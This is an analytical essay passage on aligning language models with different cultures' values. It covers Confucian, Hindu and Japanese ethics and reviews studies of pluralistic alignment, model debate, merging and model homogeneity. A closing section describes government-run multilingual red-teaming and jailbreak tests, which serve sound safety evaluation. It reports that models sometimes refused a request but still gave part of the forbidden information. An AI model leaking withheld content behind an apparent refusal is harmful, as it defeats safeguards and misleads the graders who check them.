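If the liberal procedure isn't neutral, philosophers from other traditions may offer alternatives. The Confucian scholar Chenyang Li has argued for harmony as an approach to world politics, first in *The Confucian Ideal of Harmony* (2006) and later in a book. Li rejects the idea that harmony means everyone agreeing, which is how English-speaking readers tend to understand the word. As Metz (2016) summarizes him, Confucian harmony is not mere peace, sameness, agreement or conformity to a fixed order. Confucius's *Analects* says that cultivated people seek harmony and not sameness. The *Zuo zhuan*, an ancient chronicle, compares harmony to a soup in which a cook balances fish, vinegar and salt, and describes a minister who agrees with everything his ruler says as no more useful than water added to water.

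According to a review of *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Li holds that people achieve harmony by adjusting their differences so that they can all flourish. This is close to agreeing on conduct for different reasons, except that the conduct can keep changing as people adjust to one another. Li's account also counts against some of what families do in the name of harmony. One husband told his children not to ask their mother too much and to be as positive as possible around her, which is closer to sameness than to harmony.

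The weakness of harmony as a value is that it doesn't specify who should adjust. In one family, the eldest uncle, who had the final say, opposed telling the grandmother her diagnosis. The uncle who paid most of the bills agreed, and everyone else went along. The family could have called this harmony, but the grandmother had no say. China's government made a "harmonious society" an official goal in the 2000s, and Chinese internet users soon began describing censored posts as "harmonized". *Soup, harmony, and disagreement* argues that harmony and the freedom to differ can support each other, but accepts that they may always come into conflict.

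Confucianism has never been the only philosophy in China. *Tension and harmony* (Chiu, 2017) discusses tensions between harmony and other Confucian ideas, and between Confucianism and Daoism. In the fifth century BCE, Mozi attacked the Confucians for putting family first and called for equal concern for everyone. Reformers in the 1910s blamed Confucian family duties for much of what was wrong with China. In South Korea, women's groups campaigned for decades against a law that made a man the legal head of each family, while Confucian associations defended it. A court ruled against the law in 2005, and parliament abolished it. A model that always gave Koreans the associations' view would favor one side of a dispute among Koreans.

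### Dharma that depends on the person

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), IBM researcher Kush Varshney argues that current alignment methods repeat a colonial pattern because they treat one morality, usually a Western one, as absolute. He offers the Hindu concept of *dharma*, or right behaviour, as an alternative. Hindus have debated it for centuries through stories and art as well as argument. It includes *viśeṣa-dharma*, the particular duties that depend on who a person is and on the situation, as opposed to duties everyone shares. Varshney wants alignment to be open in several ways, including to kinds of knowledge that developers usually exclude.

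Under this approach, the daughter's decision about disclosure would depend on her role, her father's stage of life and what he still has to do, rather than on a single rule. In a famous scene from the epic *Mahabharata*, Yudhishthira, known for never lying, tells his enemy Drona that "Ashvatthama" is dead and adds under his breath that he means an elephant. Drona believes that his son of that name has died and gives up fighting. Yudhishthira's side wins, but his chariot, which had always floated above the ground, sinks to the earth. Readers have argued ever since about whether he did right, and Varshney values the tradition for this sort of argument.

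Duties that vary with the person have an ugly history in India, however, because they varied with caste. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the Indian constitution and was born into a caste treated as untouchable, publicly burned a classical text on dharma in 1927 and later argued that caste could not end while Hindus held such scriptures sacred. Indian Muslims and Christians also have no particular reason to want an assistant that starts from dharma. Varshney can reply that his version welcomes criticism and claims no authority over everyone, but it still needs a way to rule out unacceptable duties. It is hard to see what could do that except a standard that applies to everybody, which would bring back part of the universalism he wanted to avoid.

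### Watsuji on persons as relations

The Japanese philosopher Watsuji Tetsurō went further and questioned the idea of the individual that Rawls starts from. His *Ethics*, whose first volume appeared in 1937, begins with the Japanese word for human being, *ningen*, which is written with the characters for "person" and "between". Watsuji thought that people exist in their relations with each other, as a parent and child are parent and child only because of one another. Individuals still matter, because a person has to stand apart from the group before freely returning to it, and Watsuji held that ethics consists of this movement back and forth.

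Watsuji's view can support telling the father as well as keeping the family's secret. If the relation between father and daughter matters most, a secret she has to guard in every conversation damages it. Li, Walker and Nie list psychological abandonment among the harms of family control, and some of the patients they interviewed described illness as something nobody around them would mention. A defender of the right to know would also advise telling the father, but for a different reason.

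Watsuji's Japanese critics are as much a part of Japanese philosophy as he is, and they saw the danger in his view early on. He treated the state as the highest form of community, which suited the government of the time. The Marxist Tosaka Jun attacked his work as conservative ideology in 1935 and died in prison ten years later. After the war, the political theorist Maruyama Masao argued that Japan needed people capable of independent judgement.

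### Whether a model can be a party

All these proposals were written for people. MacIntyre's conversation needs participants who can discover that their own tradition has failed them, and Gabriel's consensus needs people who still endorse its principles after living with them. A language model can argue both sides fluently and change its answer when an objection is good, but as far as anyone can tell, it isn't committed to a position of its own. A sentence about nationality in the prompt can change its values, and its developer can replace them in the next version. If Qwen and GPT agreed about terminal diagnoses, this would show that two companies had trained their models to give similar advice, not that Chinese and American families had agreed.

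A model is a poor record of the human conversation. Written text overrepresents people who write a lot, and Ziaei's experiment showed that post-training can remove much of the disagreement that a pretrained model had learned. A Chinese model that firmly recommended shielding the father would not accurately record even Chinese opinion, because it would leave out the views of most Chinese patients.

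This question would deserve another look if a future system held stable values and gave reasons for them across years of use, as one might. Even then, the system would not face the consequences that a person dying of cancer does. For now, a model can do a lot to help people with different values understand each other, but it can't make an agreement for them.

The consent that counts therefore has to come from people, and it matters which ones. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Unforced Consensus and Dialogue Modes of Human Rights Understanding* (1997), which reports on the Bangkok workshop's discussion of Taylor's proposal, ends with the question of who the dialogue partners should be. Governments and companies are the easiest to invite. But Lee Kuan Yew could speak for Singapore's government, not for every Singaporean, and a developer in Bengaluru or Seoul doesn't represent its model's users just because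 it shares their language. The people most affected are often the hardest to reach, like the Indian patients whose relatives kept them out of the survey.

The daughter's request has the same gap, because her father's view is missing whichever tradition the assistant draws on. She is the one typing, so an assistant that tries to please its user will tend to settle the matter with her alone. It can suggest that she find out what he wants to know, and Confucians, liberals and followers of Watsuji could all give reasons for that. But if he has already told her that he wants the truth, the three groups may well still disagree about whether his answer is final.

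## Attempts to align models across cultures and put them into dialogue

A developer whose users live in several countries has to decide what counts as a good answer to a disputed question before training a model to give one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralism that the developer could aim for.

The targets are easiest to tell apart on one question. Suppose pollsters ask whether an adult should turn down a job abroad to stay near ageing parents. In country A, 60 percent say yes and 40 percent say no. In country B, 20 percent say yes and 80 percent say no. (The figures are invented.)

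An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable at a given time. Staying and leaving both have real support in countries A and B, so users in either country would get much the same reply, with the case for each.

A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever view the user specifies. If a user asks how someone who puts parents first would decide, the model answers that they would stay, whichever country that person lives in. If the user asks for the view of "a person from country B", it is less clear which answer the model should give, because a fifth of the people there would stay. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such broad labels can reduce a group to a stereotype.

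A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. In the notation of *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the target is

$$P_M(y\mid x,g)\approx P_H(y\mid x,g)$$

where x is the question, y an answer and g the chosen group. P_M is the model's probability of giving that answer and P_H is the share of people who give it. The model would say yes in 60 of 100 conversations about country A and in 20 of 100 about country B. This is what a researcher needs for simulating a survey, but it is an odd way to advise anybody, since each user gets one answer and chance decides which.

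Matching both countries at once requires deciding how much weight to give each. If they count equally, the target is 40 percent yes. If A has nine times as many people as B and every person counts equally, the target is 56 percent, and B has little effect on it.

Many alignment methods have a simpler aim than any of these, which is to make the model give the majority's answer. In country A, where 60% of people say yes, a model that always says yes is 40 percentage points away from the real split, while one that flips a coin is only 10 points away. In country B, where 80% say yes, always saying yes is 20 points off and flipping a coin is 30 points off. A method can therefore make a model more accurate about a country's majority answer but less accurate about how opinion there is divided.

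Each target also has a weakness that more data won't fix. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable enough for the Overton window, and being too lenient gives fringe views false balance. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. For steerable models, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that even when steering changes an answer, the new one may not represent the group faithfully. This problem matters most here because, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), researchers who want a model to fit a culture usually try to steer it.

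None of the three targets requires agreement. An Overton answer comes closest to the weakest form of reconciliation, in which each side can state the other's view accurately.

### Training on a population's survey answers

The most direct way to make a model answer like a population is to train it on that population's answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* with Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, and Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese one. They tested the models on the World Values Survey question about the importance of God. In China, 52 percent of respondents chose 1, the lowest option, while 39 percent in the United States chose 10.

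They sorted the respondents into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, using Slovakia as a stand-in for Poland, which was missing from that round of the survey. Each model answered 100 times as a member of each group. The distance between the model's answers and the group's is

$$\hat W_1=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_{\text{people}}(k)-F_{\text{model}}(k)\right|$$

where F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. If everybody in a group answers 1 and the model always answers 4, the two shares differ by 1 at k = 1, 2 and 3, so the distance is 3/9, or 0.33. Multiplying by nine turns any distance back into points on the scale.

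For each model, Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the five groups it matched worst. All of Bielik's were American and all of Qwen's were Chinese. They then trained each model on its five groups' most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, none of them about religion. They used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. The training took less than 15 minutes per model. These are the average distances, with the later figures calculated from the published changes:

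| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik before | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Bielik after training on five American groups | 0.250 | 0.217 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3-4B before | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on five Chinese groups | 0.520 | 0.285 | 0.301 |

Training moved Bielik closer to all five of its American target groups, by 16.8 percent on average. But it moved slightly further from the other American groups, so its distance to Americans overall fell only a little, and its distance to Chinese people rose by almost half. The five groups furthest from Bielik were all American before the training, and all Chinese and aged 50 or over afterwards. Across all 63 groups, the average distance rose slightly, by about 0.013.

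Qwen did even worse. Training it on Chinese answers moved its responses closer to Americans' and widened their distance from Chinese people's to nearly five points on a ten-point scale.

Czolgowski and Iyasele describe Bielik's result as moving bias from one culture to another, because the added parameters shift the answers for every group, not only the targets. They suspect that Qwen failed because it is small and its post-training had taught it to speak respectfully of religion. Another explanation for both results is that training changed how the models use numbers rather than teaching them about either culture. This seems more likely because both models gave higher numbers for Chinese people after training, although one had learned from Americans and the other from Chinese. A single question isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but adding one on which the higher number is the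 typical Chinese answer would have been an easy check.

The method also trains only on the most common answer, so it probably narrows the range of opinion within each group, as survey training did in Ziaei's experiment.

The evidence that local data helps is somewhat better for Japan. In 2024 Yuu Jinnai compared Japanese models that had learned preferences from mostly English material with one trained on a Japanese collection of everyday moral judgments. Both kinds of training data improved the models' agreement with Japanese judgments, but the Japanese collection improved it more. Moral common sense evidently carries over only partly between the languages.

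### Putting local answers into the prompt

In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) changed only the prompt, leaving the model's parameters as they were. They used 237 statements that Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein had made in 2023 from World Values Survey questions. Each statement has a gap and two options, such as "Religion is _ to me" with *important* or *unimportant*. Before each one, they showed the model five other statements, already completed with the majority answer from the target country. The idea is that seeing a few of a country's opinions might lead the model to reproduce the others.

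They tested five models, each in 3 to 12 languages, which included Korean but not Chinese, Japanese or Hindi. They asked each question ten times and looked at those where the model had not matched the majority every time. In Korean, the five examples improved the answers of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 63 percent of these questions, left 24 percent unchanged and made 13 percent worse. For Cohere's Command R, the figures were 59, 34 and 7 percent. Both models improved on slightly more questions in English with American answers (70 and 65 percent). BLOOMZ, an older multilingual model, got worse on 24 to 39 percent of the questions, depending on the language.

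These figures overstate how well the method works. Choenni and Shutova left out every question that a model had already answered perfectly, and scores on those questions could only have fallen. For Llama 3 in English, this excluded 120 of the 237 questions. They also counted a question as a failure if the model got it right nine times out of ten, and such a question will often reach ten out of ten by luck.

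The method worked best when the five example statements were the ones worded most like the test question. With these, Llama 3 improved on 73 percent of the questions about American values that it had not already answered perfectly. Randomly chosen American opinions worked less well. In one successful case, the question and all five examples were about immigration. If the model had a stored American framework that a few opinions could activate, opinions about banks or family should have helped nearly as much. It seems to have relied on the examples' similarity to the question. The method is therefore a reasonable way to fill in a missing survey answer, but its results are poor evidence that a model can adopt a country's outlook from a few opinions.

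Like most such work, the method aligns the model with the majority answer. In country A, where 60 percent of people choose one answer, the target would be for the model to choose it 100 percent of the time. Choenni and Shutova suggest that a softer target might better reflect divided populations.

### One large model with several advisers

A developer can combine several models if no single one represents everybody. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) pairs a large model with a set of small "community models" that inform its responses. The researchers made six of these by fine-tuning copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on mostly American news and social media posts from the political left, centre and right.

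When a user asks a question, each community model first writes a comment. What happens next depends on the target. For an Overton answer, the large model reads all six comments and summarizes them in one reply. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best fits the requested view and bases its reply on that. For a distributional answer, it reads the comments one at a time, records its probabilities for each option after each comment, and averages them:

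$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,d_i$$

Here d_i is the set of probabilities after comment i, and w_i is the population share of the community the comment comes from. Suppose the large model gives staying near the parents a probability of 90 percent after a comment from family-minded people, and 10 percent after one from career-minded people. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted average is 58 percent, close to country A's real split.

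The method helped with all three targets. With ChatGPT as the large model, human judges found its Overton answers more pluralistic than those it gave when prompted to reflect diverse values, which tended to follow an "on one hand, on the other" template. But on average, only 51.2 percent of the community models' comments were recognizably reflected in the final summary, and about a third of its sentences came from the large model alone.

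The distributional results are the most relevant to Japan and India. Feng and colleagues compared the models' answers to international opinion polls with those of real respondents, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, so lower is better. They didn't report separate figures for China or South Korea. These are the results for ChatGPT:

| Setup | United States | Japan | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
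| ChatGPT alone | 0.408 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.423 |
| With the comment of one community model | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.407 | 0.408 |
| With the average over six comments | 0.288 | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.321 |

It is strange that six models trained mostly on American politics bring ChatGPT so much closer to Japanese and Indian opinion. One community's comment hardly helps (middle row), while averaging over six helps a lot. ChatGPT alone puts nearly all its probability on one option, and an average of several different sets of probabilities is usually flatter than the sets that go into it. Much of the gain may come from flattening ChatGPT's probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues' similarity scores for Indian models have the same problem. A fair control would flatten ChatGPT's own probabilities by the same amount without any comments.

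Feng and colleagues also trained a community model for each continent on collected descriptions of customs. Adding the Asian model reduced the distance to Japanese and Indian opinion by a further 5.2 percent, and adding the African one reduced the distance to Nigerian and Kenyan opinion by 6.7 percent. These gains are better evidence because the added model was the only change. But they are small, and a model that covers both Japan and India is hardly specific to either country.

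The main attraction of this design is that a company could replace the Asian adviser with separate ones from Seoul, Chennai and Osaka without retraining the large model, although the large model still selects what to keep. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to produce the range of views itself, which avoids running separate advisers but makes it harder to add a community later.

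### Korean, Chinese and American models in debate

The advisers in *Modular Pluralism* do not communicate with one another. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had models exchange arguments. They tested all 21 possible pairs of seven models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 are American, EXAONE 3 is Korean, Yi 1.5 and InternLM 2.5 are Chinese, and Aya 23 and SeaLLM 3 are multilingual.

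The material was NormAd, the same collection of etiquette stories on which Sarvam-M did badly, with about 2,600 stories from 75 countries. A debate has one round:

1. Each model reads the country, the relevant rule and the story, and gives a verdict (acceptable, unacceptable or neither).
2. Each model comments on the other's verdict.
3. Each model reads both verdicts and both comments, and gives a final verdict.
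4. If the final verdicts differ, a larger judge, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, reads the exchange and decides.

Averaged over all pairs, the two models scored 66.4 and 67.5 percent alone, 69.1 and 74.2 percent after the exchange, and 76.3 percent with the judge's help. These are the results for some of the pairs:

| Pair | Each model alone | Final verdict after debate |
|---|---|---|
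| Llama 3 and Gemma 2 (both American) | 63.7%, 68.9% | 79.7% |
| Yi 1.5 and InternLM 2.5 (both Chinese) | 70.7%, 67.8% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3 and Yi 1.5 | 63.7%, 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 and InternLM 2.5 | 68.9%, 67.8% | 78.5% |
| EXAONE 3 and Llama 3 | 63.5%, 63.7% | 75.4% |
| EXAONE 3 and Yi 1.5 | 63.5%, 70.7% | 75.5% |

Pairing models from different countries brought no obvious advantage. The all-American pair tied for first place with the pair of Gemma 2 and Aya. Given the same rule and story but no debate, the judge scored 79.2 percent, better than all but those two pairs. Debate mainly helps someone who can only run small models, and even then the need for a large judge reduces the saving.

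The Korean model, EXAONE, behaved differently from the rest. It scored 63.5 percent alone and between 63.5 and 66.1 percent after its six debates, while its partners gained between 7 and 11 points. Its comments evidently helped its partners more than theirs helped it. Its errors also overlapped least with those of other models. If an answer counted as correct whenever either model in a pair got it right, EXAONE and Yi would score 90.8 percent, against 77.3 for Llama 3 and Yi. These unusual errors could reflect a distinct Korean perspective, but they could also occur if EXAONE simply overuses one of the three answers, and the published scores don't rule that out.

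Ki and colleagues compared cultural groups by dividing the accuracy for each by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, so 1 means equal treatment:

| Group of countries | No rule given | Rule given | Rule and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.972 |
| West and South Asian | 0.894 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| African-Islamic | 0.824 | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| Orthodox European | 0.831 | 0.931 | 0.950 |
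| Latin American | 0.887 | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Average of all eight groups | 0.905 | 0.960 | 0.972 |

Telling the models the rule did far more than debating it. For the Confucian and South Asian groups, debate changed almost nothing. (The paper also says that only 19.1 percent of final decisions about Confucian countries were correct, which is hard to square with a ratio of 0.972.)

Because the prompt included the rule, the models debated how it applied to a story and didn't need any knowledge of their own countries. The researchers also took a right answer for every story from a published guide to etiquette. A dispute about whether to tell a father that he is dying has no such answer, so nobody could score the debate by counting correct decisions. The study shows that models from different countries can correct each other's reasoning. Reconciling values would require a debate in which both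 sides understand the facts and the rule and still disagree.

An earlier project, CulturePark, produced training data by having models play people of different nationalities in conversation. Each conversation is based on one model's picture of both countries, so it has the same weakness as a persona prompt.

### Merging models

Developers can also combine models by averaging their parameters, which they call merging. In the simplest form, each parameter of the new model is

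$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

where θ_A and θ_B are the matching parameters of the two models and α sets their shares. This works only if the parameters do match, which in practice means that both models descend from the same base model. Nobody can average EXAONE and Llama this way.

The best-known merger of models across languages comes from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In 2024 its researchers combined a Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all built on the same Mistral model, and used an automated search to decide how much each contributed. The merged model solved Japanese mathematics problems far better than any of the three. They also merged the Japanese model with an English one that handles images, and the result did well on questions about Japanese scenes. In both cases the original models had different skills that didn't conflict, such as Japanese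 and arithmetic.

If two parent models give the conflicting answers of countries A and B, merging them in equal shares would at best produce an average near 40 percent yes, which describes neither country. The result could be worse, because averaging parameters does not necessarily average opinions. The merged model might drift towards the parent whose post-training had the stronger effect. A simple experiment would merge two versions of one base model, each fine-tuned on a different country's opinions, and compare the merged model's answers with those of people in both countries.

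### What agreement between models proves

Suppose a Chinese and an American model discuss the job abroad and both end up recommending that the user take it. Before crediting the discussion, one has to know how often they would have agreed anyway. If each model recommends leaving with probability p, and the two choose independently, they agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree})=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If p is 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Finding 70 percent agreement after a debate would therefore give a researcher almost no information, since it is only 2 percentage points higher.

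Models may well be more alike than that. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions from real users, such as requests for slogans or metaphors, and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They converted the answers to vectors and found an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models. DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o, so it was about as close to an American model as to a Chinese one. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

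Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but can't confirm either. They conclude that a group of models may not offer diversity if its members had similar training. This applies to debates between models and to panels of model advisers.

Researchers disagree about how alike the models are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, and so receive high similarity scores. They collected pairs of answers that responded to the same request with clearly different ideas. The typical pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs from Jiang and colleagues' study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often,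 so some excess similarity remains, but Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to know whether the hivemind is real.

Their own data also shows striking uniformity. They asked 15 American models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. In the original researchers' data for 43 open models, the figure was 90.2 percent. But they found that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that answers varied more when the prompt asked for variety. Neither study included human answers for comparison, and many people might also compare time to a river.

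*Artificial Hivemind* is also limited as evidence about values, because its requests were all in English and most had nothing to do with morality. Two models could write the same advertisement and still give different advice about parents. The study makes it more likely that agreement between a Chinese and an American model comes from something their training has in common, but it doesn't show this for any particular case.

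A debate can still provide evidence if researchers record the models' verdicts before and after it, as Ki and colleagues did. Before the exchange, both models were right in 29.5 percent of cases, and they mostly disagreed. Afterwards, both were right in 63.7 percent. The exchange changed their answers, but to test whether the arguments were the reason, researchers could replace one model's comment with a fluent but irrelevant one. If the other model changes its answer just as often, it is deferring rather than responding to the arguments. Researchers could also test whether the change lasts by asking about a related case in a new conversation. A person who has come to see a parent's point of view applies it again, but a model starts each conversation from the same parameters and will normally return to its original position.

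### Preferences from people in several countries

Since models can't consent for anyone, some researchers have gone back to asking people and using their choices as training data. For PRISM, a dataset Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so a developer can see whose preferences a model would learn. Almost all the conversations were in English, and participants came from an online recruitment site, which leaves out most people in China, India, Japan and South Korea.

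For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected a larger dataset. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, including India, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. The survey covered what people prefer to read, not what they would write, so it doesn't provide the comparison missing from the hivemind dispute, but it suggests that the models are less varied than their users.

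It also reveals a flaw in the usual way of collecting preferences. Developers show people two or more answers from a model and ask which is better. If every answer advises the user to follow her career, a rater in Lucknow who thinks she should stay near her parents can't express that view. The rater picks the better-written answer, and the developer records a preference for good writing. This may be partly why so few PRISM participants mentioned their values when explaining their choices. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that prompting a model to write answers that differ in values made it much easier to learn what different people want. They then used this approach to gather almost 200,000 comparisons.

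This seems to me the most useful practical result in this area, because it requires few resources and addresses a cause of the problem. But developers still have to choose a target. Even with excellent data on the preferences of people in Lucknow and Lyon, they must decide whether to average those preferences, keep them separate, or show each group the other's view.

### Tests that governments run together

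Governments have mostly cooperated on the narrower question of whether a model's safeguards work outside English. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organized a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Participants from nine Asian countries, including China, India, Japan and South Korea, tried to draw biased statements about their own societies from Claude, Llama, Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION, in English and in their own languages.

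They succeeded in both, most often with stereotypes about gender. The exercise is valuable because local people decided what counted as offensive, including stereotypes that an American tester wouldn't recognize. It can't be used to determine which model or language is worst, because the volunteers were looking for failures rather than measuring how often they occur.

In 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, ran a more systematic test. Singapore, Japan, South Korea, the European Union and several other members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean and Telugu, but not Hindi. They translated several thousand requests on topics such as violent crime, privacy and copyright, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Another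 model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades.

Safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaks. The automatic grader made enough mistakes that the institutes recommended keeping people involved. Models sometimes refused a request but then gave part of the forbidden information, which a careless grader would count as a refusal.

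The institutes could agree on this test because officials in Tokyo, Nairobi and Brussels all want a model to refuse to help a burglar, though their reasons may differ. No comparable shared standard exists for advice about parents or dying patients, and the institutes didn't try to write one. China doesn't belong to the network, so institutes elsewhere handled even the Mandarin part of the test.
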